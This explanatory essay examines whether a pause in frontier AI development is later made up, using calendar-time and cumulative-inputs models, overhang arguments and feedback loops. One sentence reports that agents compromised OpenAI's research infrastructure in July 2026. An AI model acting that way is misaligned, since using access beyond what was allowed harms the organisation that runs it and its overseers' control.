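# Is an AI pause later erased? Calendar-time and cumulative-inputs models of AI progress

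## What it means for a pause to be erased

An AI pause is a period in which a rule or agreement stops the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), after which development resumes. Proposed pauses vary widely in length. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, from a 2023 debate, discusses a six-month pause. The pause in Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026, lasts five years. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China halt frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

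Supporters of a pause want time for safety research, lawmaking or talks with a rival country. How much time they get depends partly on what happens afterwards. If developers carry on from where they stopped, a one-year pause delays every later system by a year. If they instead jump to the level they would have reached without the pause, then within a few years systems arrive on the same dates as if nobody had paused, and the pause has been erased.

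### Compute, software and running totals

The main input to AI is computing power, or compute. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes in this the specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them, and notes that the compute behind machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is roughly a fourfold rise each year. A company divides its compute among serving paying customers (inference), training the next model, and running trials to test new methods. Experiment compute is the compute spent on finding better algorithms rather than on training the final model.

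Astral Codex Ten distinguishes between people learning cleverer ways to make AIs and the same budget buying faster hardware. Software efficiency measures the first, as the amount of capability a unit of compute yields with the algorithms available at the time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If methods become twice as efficient, a training run on the same chips for the same number of days provides twice as much effective compute.

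A stock is an accumulated total, such as all the chips now in data centres or all the compute developers have spent on AI so far. A flow is a rate, such as the number of chips factories ship in a month. A pause acts on flows. For example, a ban on large training runs cuts the flow of training compute to zero, but factories keep shipping chips, so the stock of chips is larger when the ban ends than when it began. Much of the disagreement about pauses is over which stock capability depends on, and whether that stock keeps growing during the pause.

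### What a pause can stop

The effect of a pause depends on what it stops. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the compute available for the largest training run quadruples in a year and software efficiency doubles, so that effective compute grows eightfold. After a one-year ban on large training runs alone, developers could start a run with eight times the effective compute of their last one. If the ban also halted research on algorithms, the increase would be fourfold, all of it from chips. If chip production stopped too, the next run could use no more effective compute than the last.

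The narrowest kind of pause is a ban on training runs alone. Anthropic provides a current example. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, while its research continued. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data.) Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

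In the same model, a rule that restricts the use of new models in research has a much larger effect. If a company waited 14 days before using each new model in its own AI research, throughout the years of fastest progress, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Six weeks without pretraining would cause a delay of only days, though the comparison is not quite fair because the pause happens once and the waiting period is repeated.

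OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another limit on training. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they understand their systems better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the idea good but weaker than the alternatives. One difficulty, which Pachocki concedes, is that the limit doesn't cover advances outside pretraining.

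A wider pause would also cover research. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, allows for a pause in which a company stops only its frontier training runs and for one in which it also stops small-scale capabilities research. The simplest way to enforce the wider kind may be to require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes. This would leave no compute for training or experiments, but companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues more generally that governments can monitor chips far more easily than ideas, so any compute that escapes the restriction becomes more powerful as algorithms improve.

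A halt to chip production takes longer to undo than a halt to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent chips with almost no wait, while a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. A developer could therefore scale up at once after a training ban if chips were plentiful. If the pause had stopped factory construction, the missing chips would take years to arrive, whatever anyone was willing to pay. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* is sceptical of sudden jumps, but grants that a sharp jump is more likely when a pause holds back a single input and everything else continues at the same speed, though much depends on which input.

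### The two pure models

The view that a pause gets erased has a very short formula:

capability = f(t)

This is the calendar-time model, where t is the date and f is some rising function. The date stands in for everything that grows whether or not a ban is in force, such as the supply of cheap chips, the stock of ideas published elsewhere, and the money waiting to be invested. When the ban ends, developers build whatever is possible by that date.

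The opposite view is the cumulative-inputs model:

capability = f(K)

K is the sum of the compute, research effort and money used so far, measured in a common unit, which is already a simplification. If a pause stops these inputs from date 0 to date P, the total stays at K(0) and capability, f(K), does not change. If the inputs then resume exactly where they left off, the total at any later date t is K(t − P). Capability is then f(K(t − P)), which is the old curve shifted right by the length of the pause.

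How much of the delay lasts depends on whether work resumes "exactly where it left off." If chips and budgets have grown during the pause, developers spend faster after the restart than they did before it, so K climbs more steeply and part of the delay fades, even though capability still depends only on the total. Mixed models of this kind lie between the pure calendar-time and cumulative-inputs models.

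In *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts in 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simplified models. In one, there is an underlying progress curve, and a developer catches up to it after the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length t sets capability back by t. The models differ in the amount of overhang, a term with many meanings in this literature. Stein-Perlman uses it for the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, mainly by scaling up training compute. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of compute.

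Stein-Perlman's post includes a graph with time on the horizontal axis and either capability or the size of the largest training run on the vertical axis. A red line climbs steadily and shows progress without a pause. Three other lines branch off from it when the pause begins. When the pause ends, the purple line, which has nearly full overhang, rises steeply until it rejoins the red one. The green line has no overhang and climbs at the old slope, so it runs parallel to the red line but always later. The blue line has some overhang, so it makes up part of the lost ground but stays behind the red line. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the purple and green lines but says he does not know where.

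To narrow it down, he imagines that somebody in 2018 had carried out a training run as large as the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, and asks how much weaker the result would have been. If it would have been hardly weaker, compute accounts for nearly all of the progress, and anyone with a large stock of chips after a pause can make a sudden jump in capability. If it would have been much weaker, methods and experience matter a great deal, and the question is then whether they accumulate during a pause or only through doing the work. In a footnote, he describes two further extremes. Developers may be able to turn large sums of money efficiently into compute and capability, or a run much larger than any before it may waste nearly all the extra spending.

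### Lasting delay, recovered share and restart speed

Three measures make the outcomes comparable. They all refer to milestones, a milestone being any given level of capability.

The *lasting delay* is how much later a milestone arrives than it would have without the pause. The *recovered share* is the part of the pause's length that developers have made up by then:

recovered share = 1 − (lasting delay ÷ length of the pause)

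A recovered share of 0 means a full delay, and a share of 1 means the pause is erased. The *restart speed* is the rate of progress just after the pause divided by the rate just before it.

Suppose a pause stops all progress for one year, and three milestones would otherwise have come 3, 12 and 36 months after its start.

| Due without the pause | Arrival, calendar-time model | Recovered share | Arrival, cumulative-inputs model | Recovered share |
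|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 12 (9 months late) | 0.25 | Month 15 (12 months late) | 0 |
| Month 12 | Month 12 (on time) | 1 | Month 24 (12 months late) | 0 |
| Month 36 | Month 36 (on time) | 1 | Month 48 (12 months late) | 0 |

Under the calendar-time model, a year's progress arrives at the moment of the restart, so the restart speed is in principle infinite. In practice, the jump would take as long as a large training run. Under the cumulative-inputs model, the restart speed is 1, so there is no jump and every later milestone is twelve months late.

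Even a pause that developers later make up in full (the top row) delays the milestones that were due during it, which helps anyone who needed those months. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* accounts for this by measuring the delay at each milestone and defining the overall delay as the largest of these, because a rival can overtake at any level of capability, not only the last. In that model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so the first milestone after the restart is late by the pause's full length and the final one by less.

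The recovered share depends on both the restart speed and how long that speed lasts. If progress after a one-year pause runs at twice its old rate, developers make up a month of the delay every month, and the delay is gone after a year. At one and a half times the old rate, it takes two years. If the faster progress ends sooner, part of the delay is permanent.

Delays in months are also safer to compare than jumps in capability, because the amount of progress made in a month varies. This matters most in the takeoff period, when AI systems speed up AI research, here meaning the time from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The AI Futures Project uses 18 months for this period in a worked example. In Gan's mathematical version of the example, which uses illustrative numbers, capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and covers the other half in the last three. A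 jump of "three months' progress" would be barely noticeable at the start of such a period and enormous at the end.

Lifland and Amodei seem to disagree about how much of Anthropic's six-week delay is recovered. Lifland's figure of two to three days lost gives a recovered share of about 0.93 to 0.95, close to the calendar-time extreme. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is easiest to understand if most of that time stays lost. Stein-Perlman had pointed out that the choice of model also determines whether a leading developer that pauses alone keeps its lead. It does if it can catch up to the underlying curve afterwards, but if it merely resumes, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause.

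### Possible, sudden, harmful

Arguments about overhang often conflate whether progress *can* catch up after a pause with whether the pause would end suddenly. Stein-Perlman holds that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if both are true. The restriction might end suddenly because a government lets it expire or repeals it after a scare about a foreign rival, because a court strikes it down, or because companies get around it. He finds a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. If the limit instead rises in small steps, there will be no visible jump, however much capacity has built up, so a smooth restart would not by itself show that the cumulative-inputs model was right. He thinks some policies hardly raise the issue, such as those that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas.

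Whether catching up fast would do harm is a separate question. It could, for instance, leave safety researchers less time to work with the newest models, as *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggests. Someone can believe that full catch-up is possible and still favour a pause, if they think governments can lift it gradually or that the months gained are worth faster progress later. The formulas f(t) and f(K) bear only on whether catch-up is possible.

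## The case that progress returns to its old trend

The best-known argument for the calendar-time view concerns chips and comes mostly from people who oppose a pause. In 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a week of essays on whether to pause AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the standard statement of the argument in his summary of the debate, under the name "compute overhang". He was reporting the argument, and ended up open to some kinds of pause himself.

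A six-month ban on training large models might very slightly slow the search for better methods, since researchers would have fewer large models to test them on. It would not slow the improvement of chips. When the ban ended, every company would rush to train on hardware that was six months better, and progress that would have been gradual would come in "one giant jump".

Alexander also mentions a simpler reason why a six-month ban might achieve little. He writes that most people think AI companies need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway. If they can keep preparing during the ban, the run starts when it would have started without one. Developers then lose no time, so there is no catch-up jump after the ban ends.

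### How large the jump could be

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gives the fullest version of this argument from the debate in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She notes that most of the pauses campaigners were then asking for would restrict AI developers but not chipmakers, and she expects any realistic pause to do the same. Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are also used in consumer electronics and scientific computing, so a ban on improving them would meet far more political resistance.

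According to Belrose, the GPU computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continues through a pause, the same money will buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause then ends all at once, developers could use all the extra computing power for training on the first day. Belrose expects this to cause a rapid and fairly discontinuous rise in capabilities. She considers that far more dangerous than steady progress because researchers would have little time to find and correct faults in each new system.

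Some of the improvement would arrive during the pause. A language model gives better answers when it has enough compute to draft many ideas, compare them and check its own work, and cheaper hardware makes this affordable for existing models. So a ban that covers only training would not stop capability from rising, and developers might reach a few of the milestones due during the pause without training anything new.

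Belrose's figures support a large jump only after a long pause. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows by about 15% in six months and 32% in a year. Gan's figure for the compute behind machine-learning models is much higher, at a fourfold rise each year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.3 of that rise, and the remaining factor of three probably comes mainly from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. A one-year pause therefore creates a large overhang only if someone keeps buying chips for data centres during the pause.

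Belrose herself gives another reason the jump would be limited when she argues that progress without a pause would be gradual. Returns on training compute diminish fairly sharply, so 16 times the compute yields much less than 16 times the capability. The jump would still compress a decade of hardware-driven progress into one step, but it would be no bigger than the progress it replaced unless the new systems then sped up AI research.

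Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, worried more about how the prospect of a jump would affect the pause itself. The jump is foreseeable, and it grows as the pause lengthens because hardware improvements compound. A government that expects capabilities to leap almost overnight when it lifts the ban has a strong reason to keep the ban, and that reason gets stronger every year. Barnett thought society might repeatedly extend a temporary pause, or lift it only very slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he expected that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or require increasingly harsh international pressure to maintain.

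The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and overhang is one of them. In his version, algorithms as well as hardware keep improving during the pause, so ending it brings "explosive advances" that are riskier than steady progress would have been. The world would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

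Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely or how large this would be. He also doesn't oppose every pause. Under many of the settings in his models, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He says leads are now only a few months. At the rates above, cheaper hardware would add little to an overhang in that time.

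### Why the date can stand in for the inputs

None of these writers thinks that the passing of time causes progress. Suppose capability depends on hardware, H, and on software, S, both of which improve from year to year:

capability = g(H(t), S(t))

If a pause stops developers from using H and S but does not slow the growth of either, then capability at any date after the pause depends only on the values H and S have reached by then. The function g(H(t), S(t)) is then a function of t alone, which is the calendar-time model.

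If a pause of length P also halts software research, S resumes from where it stopped, and capability afterwards is g(H(t), S(t − P)). Hardware is back on its old trend, but software is late by P. If chip production and design stop as well, H is also late by P and the calendar-time model no longer applies. Belrose's conclusion is therefore about the pauses she thinks governments would actually impose. She has a different argument against a ban that covered chip factories, which is that enforcing a global ban would risk permanent tyranny.

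But it is difficult to design a slowdown that leaves nothing to accumulate. Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down urgently, concede that nearly all proposals for slowing it create some overhang. Pachocki's perplexity limit lets companies discover better training methods and keep them in reserve. If a rule moves compute from research to serving customers, companies can move it back later. If a rule makes companies wait before using new models, they will have more capable models than the ones they are using. Larsen and colleagues expect that if a company broke the perplexity limit, or the limit were relaxed, the company could catch up very quickly and perhaps return close to its original trend.

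Their discussion of unused methods adds a danger that Belrose's hardware argument lacks. Training methods are easier to copy than a warehouse full of chips, since employees can leak them and spies can steal them. A rival could therefore benefit from these methods while the company that discovered them was still obeying the limit.

### What the argument assumes

Progress returns to its old trend only if the inputs keep growing during the pause and developers can use them as soon as it ends. For the return to be a jump, the pause must also end abruptly.

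Some other opponents of a pause doubt that inputs would keep growing. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to get cheaper and more powerful, and to growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the market. On this view, a pause would probably break that momentum and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. By the arithmetic above, a dollar would then buy only about a third more computing each year.

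Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has a similar worry. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. He prefers "pacing", in which society chooses how fast development goes. His earlier essay, *Press Play To Continue*, gave the small size of today's compute overhang as one reason why now is a comparatively good time to develop AI. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to that essay, objects that overhang hardly matters because taking humans out of AI research will speed up progress by far more.

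In the discussion that followed, Leicht said he doubted that the companies and financing behind the current build-out would survive a pause. He expected AI developers to suffer substantially and some of their compute to go to other uses. Other groups would still pursue advanced AI, perhaps by different methods and out of sight of the people enforcing the pause.

Leicht and wolajacy worry that the present effort will not come back at all, or will come back in another form and under worse actors. Belrose has nearly the opposite worry, that progress will come back too fast. A single pause is unlikely to cause both outcomes, because a collapse in investment would leave much less unused hardware to produce a jump, and there is no AI winter if chips and money keep accumulating. People can also oppose a pause without taking a view on how progress would return. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the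 Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely.

The hardware argument also assumes, with little discussion, that developers could use the extra compute immediately. Having 16 times the compute helps on the first day only if a company has the data, software and staff to run a training job of that size. Companies could prepare all of this during a ban on training alone, but under a wider ban, the months of preparation that Alexander mentions would begin only when the ban ended. The chips must also be available. If their owners had committed them to other work during the pause, developers would have to get them back or wait for new ones. Such delays would slow the jump, but they would not necessarily prevent developers from eventually reaching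 the old trend.

### If the pause holds, or ends gradually

A pause need not end abruptly, although the argument assumes it will. According to Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim proposed a regulator in the 2023 debate, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would examine frontier models for signs of danger. The pause could last until the regulator was ready. Developers would then have to submit new models for inspection and could not simply train whatever their hardware allowed. Larsen and colleagues also point out that governments may keep a limit in place or lift it in stages, and in either case nobody "launches through" the overhang.

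In an email that Alexander quotes, Stein-Perlman describes a pause that never needs to end. The limit on training compute stays in force, perhaps rising a little, while algorithms improve until developers can reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) without exceeding the limit. The unused hardware exists throughout, but no company is ever allowed to train on it.

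Belrose's answer to a gradual ending is that it reduces the problem and cannot remove it, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still improve faster than it would have done without the pause. A little algebra shows how much faster. Suppose a pause lasts P years, and a government then raises the permitted level of hardware back to the best available over L years. During those L years the permitted level has to gain P + L years' worth of improvement, so it rises at

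(P + L) ÷ L = 1 + P/L

times the normal rate. After a ten-year pause, a five-year phase-out means hardware improving at three times the normal rate, and a ten-year phase-out means twice the normal rate. The ratio always stays above 1, as Belrose says, but a patient government can bring it as close to 1 as it likes. In the meantime much of the delay remains, since developers reach the old trend only at the end of the phase-out.

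Her stronger point is that governments won't be patient. She assumes that some countries stay outside the pause and keep improving their AI, though more slowly than before. As they catch up, the pausing countries would face a deadline for resuming, and political pressure to lift the ban would build just when a careful phase-out needed several more years. She also expects the question of when to lift it to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Stein-Perlman sees the same weakness in the pause that never needs to end. If the United States noticed that China was catching up, it might abandon the limit early, and companies would then use the overhang after all.

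But Barnett's argument implies that governments have a reason to lift the ban slowly, or keep it, if they can foresee the jump. Their choice probably depends on whether there is a serious rival outside the agreement, because a government that fears only the jump can wait.

A pause that governments keep in force erodes more slowly. Belrose expects it to become harder to enforce as training hardware gets cheaper and smaller. In a scenario Alexander describes, training methods and ordinary computers improve until somebody can build a cutting-edge model on a laptop, and regulators must then restrict weaker and weaker machines or accept that AI will arrive. Bostrom calls this the more extreme form of overhang, in which dangerous models run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them any longer.

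But the erosion might take decades. When Alexander tried an online tool for predicting the singularity (roughly, the point at which AI transforms the world), it gave a date of 2040. When he changed the settings to severely limit everyone's computing resources, the latest date he could get was 2070.

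## The case that a pause makes everything later

According to the hardware argument, the supply of chips, money and ideas keeps growing while developers wait. People who expect a lasting delay reply that AI progress causes much of this growth. New models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips and researchers to develop the next models. If models stop improving, these inputs grow more slowly, and developers have less to work with after the pause than they would otherwise have had.

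In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), calls this cycle a "flywheel". The company's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts of electric power in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures don't show how much of the revenue came from better models and how much came from having enough chips to serve everyone. This matters because a ban on training stops only the improvement in models.

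In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure such cycles link by link. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. A cycle's strength is the product of its links' elasticities, so if any one of them is zero, the cycle's strength is zero.

A pause therefore has to cut only one link, but its effect depends on which one. A ban on training cuts the link between chips and capability, so companies can still use their revenue to buy chips, which accumulate as an overhang. If a pause instead cuts off revenue or investment, companies don't buy those chips.

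### Which feedback loops a pause would break

Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts lists several ways in which AI progress speeds up further progress, and one in which it slows it down.

He begins with AI tools that accelerate research. In 2023 such tools were mostly a prospect. By mid-August 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 working days of effort at OpenAI for every day its research staff worked, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Emberson tracks the growth in their use in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

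Under a ban on training, researchers would keep the tools they already have and probably get better at using them, but they would not get more capable ones. How much this would slow their work depends on how much more productive better tools would make them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it has been rising. For now, progress still depends heavily on more staff and compute, and on the money to pay for them.

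Some of this money is revenue, which a ban on training would slow but not stop. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. Companies can therefore earn more from the models they already have, at least for a while. They can also make those models cheaper to run. One of OpenAI's models helped its engineers cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. A ban on selling AI services would cut off this revenue, but few proposed pauses include one.

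Investment is more fragile. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. OpenAI decides what to build based partly on progress in model capability, and technical milestones help determine when its projects go ahead. During a pause, companies would miss those milestones. Investors might not mind if they knew the pause would end in six months, since most of the profits they hope for are further off. An indefinite pause would give them much more reason to leave.

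*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, contains the same loop across the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economy-wide loops to work more slowly than the ones inside AI research, so a short pause would barely affect them.

If investment did fall, AI capability would grow more slowly both because there would be less compute and because algorithms would improve more slowly, since researchers need compute to test new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models both effects. It measures capability by how long a person would need to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. With OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending as input, the model predicts that AI will be able to do month-long tasks in 2033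 rather than 2029. This estimate is for slower compute growth, not a pause, and it assumes that AI does not start improving its own software fast enough to make up for the reduced compute.

Stein-Perlman also lists two loops that involve people. A company with leading systems finds it easier to hire and keep researchers, and exciting systems draw more people into the field. The first loop matters mainly when one company pauses alone, because its researchers can leave for a rival with newer models. The second could matter in any pause. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and companies would have less reason to keep hiring at that rate if they couldn't train new models. But one commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* doubts that a pause would put people off entering the field unless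 it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue.

Data is the input that a ban on training would affect least. Capable systems can produce training data themselves, and their conversations with users generate more. Friar (2026) writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that the usage and learning from better products flow back into the company's systems. Existing products would keep supplying such data during a pause, so developers would miss only the data that better models would have produced or that new kinds of users would have brought.

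In the loop that slows progress, frightening or unpopular capabilities may lead governments or companies to hold AI back. A pause would interrupt this loop too, because fewer alarming systems would appear. Developers might then face less resistance after the restart than they would have without a pause. Stein-Perlman nevertheless judges that the loops speed up progress on balance, which makes developers less likely to catch up after a pause.

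### Experience from earlier training runs

Even if chips and money kept growing at their old rate, developers would lack the experience they would have gained during the pause. Stein-Perlman argues that a training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations goes better if the developer did a run a tenth that size a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. He also thinks some algorithmic improvements become possible, or worth using, only at larger scales, so researchers limited to small experiments during a ban may be unable to find them.

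*Against "argument from overhang risk"* extends this to the other inputs. Many of them probably depend on each other, so that one step can't begin until another is complete. Suppose developers need to do training runs at three successive sizes, and each takes six months to prepare, train and study. A year's pause before the first run delays the third by a year. Extra chips shorten the sequence only where a shortage of chips was slowing it. Developers would recover six months if they could skip the middle run, but whether they could is a separate question.

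This argument applies most directly to a ban on large training runs, which leaves most of the feedback loops intact. It also explains a delay without assuming that investors lose interest. Its weakness is that nobody in this exchange measures how much the missing experience is worth.

### A smaller benefit or a net harm

People who raise the problem of overhang may mean that a pause achieves less than its length suggests, because developers catch up, or that it does more harm than good. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that they often don't make clear which they mean.

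A critic who claims that a pause has a smaller benefit than it seems needs to show only that developers make up some of the lost time. If they make up half of a one-year pause, later systems still arrive six months late, and even if they make up all of it, those systems arrive no earlier than they would have without the pause. To show net harm, the critic must argue that the speed of the catch-up does more harm than the pause did good.

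According to the post, a pause would do net harm only if two conditions held. First, safety researchers would have to make most of their progress by studying models that are close to superhuman. Second, developers would have to pass through near-superhuman levels so fast after the pause that safety research was further behind at the same level of capability than it would have been without a pause. The post disputes the second condition and sets the first aside.

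In one comparison, capability either rises by one point in each of ten periods, or stays at zero for nine periods and rises by ten points in the last. The case for the steady rise is that it is safer because researchers can work with each new level, but this assumes that danger begins only at ten points. If danger begins at two, the steady path reaches it in the second period, while the pause delays it until the last. The comparison also assumes that developers gain all ten points at the end, and that lessons from harmless models still apply to dangerous ones.

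How much time researchers could lose with powerful models depends on how long the final stretch would have taken without a pause. The post estimates perhaps a couple of years. For researchers to lose much of that time, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. If catching up took as long as the final stretch would have taken without a pause, researchers would lose no time. If superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause gives researchers time they would not have had at all. The post accepts that a pause of a few years gains less if superhuman AI was unlikely to arrive in those years.

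In Gan's model, catching up can make a pause safer. A company runs a risk for as long as it stays at a dangerous level of capability. Pausing adds time at one level, but compute keeps growing, so the company then spends less time at the later levels. If nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, the two effects cancel out when the pause starts at month 12.8. Starting earlier lowers the total risk, and starting later raises it. Fast catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed. A critic who claims that a pause does net harm therefore needs evidence about how danger depends on speed, as well as evidence that developers catch up.

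The post's rule of thumb is that a side effect is usually smaller than the main effect, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that overhang outweighs the delay. That is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle the question for any particular pause.

### If only the largest training runs stop

The post expects a pause to reduce demand for nearly every input, including chips, research and the tools for large training runs. Its commenters dispute this, and theirs is the most serious objection to the case for a lasting delay. One of them imagines a three-year pause during which Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, releases three generations of graphics processors, each four times better than the last. The same money would then buy 64 times as much compute. The commenter also assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 64 and that companies double their spending on the largest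 run every year, for another factor of 8. The first run after the pause would then have about 32,000 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

That figure is too high. Belrose's trend for the price of computing implies that hardware improves by a factor of about 2.3 in three years, not 64. The total is about 500 with the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Cunningham and colleagues use and the commenter's own assumption about spending, which would still be an enormous jump.

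The post's author replies by asking whether Nvidia really ignores expected demand when it plans production, and whether AI companies would keep raising their budgets throughout a ten-year pause. The author takes the chip shortage of 2023, which happened during a boom, as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously. They would presumably be even more cautious if their largest customers bought less. The commenter answers that the shortage may only reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and for running existing models. The point about running models has become much stronger since then, now that OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users.

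Another commenter accepts that under a thorough pause on AI research, only hardware would improve meaningfully. But this commenter thinks the only realistic pause is a government ban on the largest training runs, which would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. Other research would continue, funded by revenue from existing models, and new companies could use the time to catch up with the leaders.

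How AI companies use compute supports this objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Some of those experiments may have been large enough for a ban to cover, but most research into better methods could probably continue.

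OpenAI restricted its own research twice in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, and the compute going into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply. On August 7, it imposed tighter security rules on a single class of models, called Astra. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers had moved much of their work to models the new rules didn't cover. This was one week at one company, and it doesn't show that the substitute work was equally useful, but it does suggest that a narrow ban mostly redirects research rather than reducing it.

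Evidence from other fields may not apply to AI. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found that overhang is uncommon. But a short objection published by AI Impacts is that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend more on compute.

Anyone who expects a lasting delay must therefore show that the inputs themselves stop or slow down, and by how much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability depends only on the total stock of chips, that none wear out, and that growth returns to its old rate when the pause ends. The lasting delay then depends on chip sales during the pause:

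| Chip sales during the pause | Delay from a one-year pause | Delay from a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing as before | None | None |
| Stay at their level on the first day | 4 months | 12 months |
| Fall at once to half that level | 7 months | 16 months |
| Stop | 12 months | 24 months |

Even if chip sales stopped growing on the first day of a one-year pause, developers would recover about eight months of it, because chips would keep arriving. The pause would cause a full year's delay only if chip sales and research nearly stopped, or if developers could not use the extra chips without experience with large training runs.

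## Models in which part of the delay fades

Developers need better algorithms as well as more chips, and a pause can stop progress on either one while the other continues. Several models combine hardware and software in one set of equations. In all of them, capability depends on a running total, as in the cumulative-inputs model, but the lasting delay can range from the full length of the pause to zero.

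### A total fed by a growing flow

The simplest of these models has three quantities. T is the training flow, meaning the number of computing operations a developer spends on training each year. S is software efficiency. E is effective compute, the total built up so far. Training adds to that total at a rate that depends on how many operations the developer spends and how good its software is on the day:

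dE/dt = T × S

Capability tends to rise each time effective compute multiplies, so the natural measure of speed is the percentage rate at which E grows. Call it r:

r = (T × S) ÷ E

Now let n be the rate at which T × S itself grows, as chips and software improve. The top of the fraction grows at rate n and the bottom at rate r, so r grows at the difference between them:

dr/dt = r(n − r)

The rate of progress, r, rises when it is below n, the combined growth rate of hardware and software, and falls when it is above n. Without intervention, it settles at n.

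A ban on training sets T to zero, so E stops growing. When the ban ends, T × S jumps to whatever the chips and algorithms of that date allow. If both have improved, T × S is now large compared with E, so r starts well above n and progress is fast. But as E grows, the same T × S adds a smaller and smaller percentage to it, and r falls back to n even if no one slows down.

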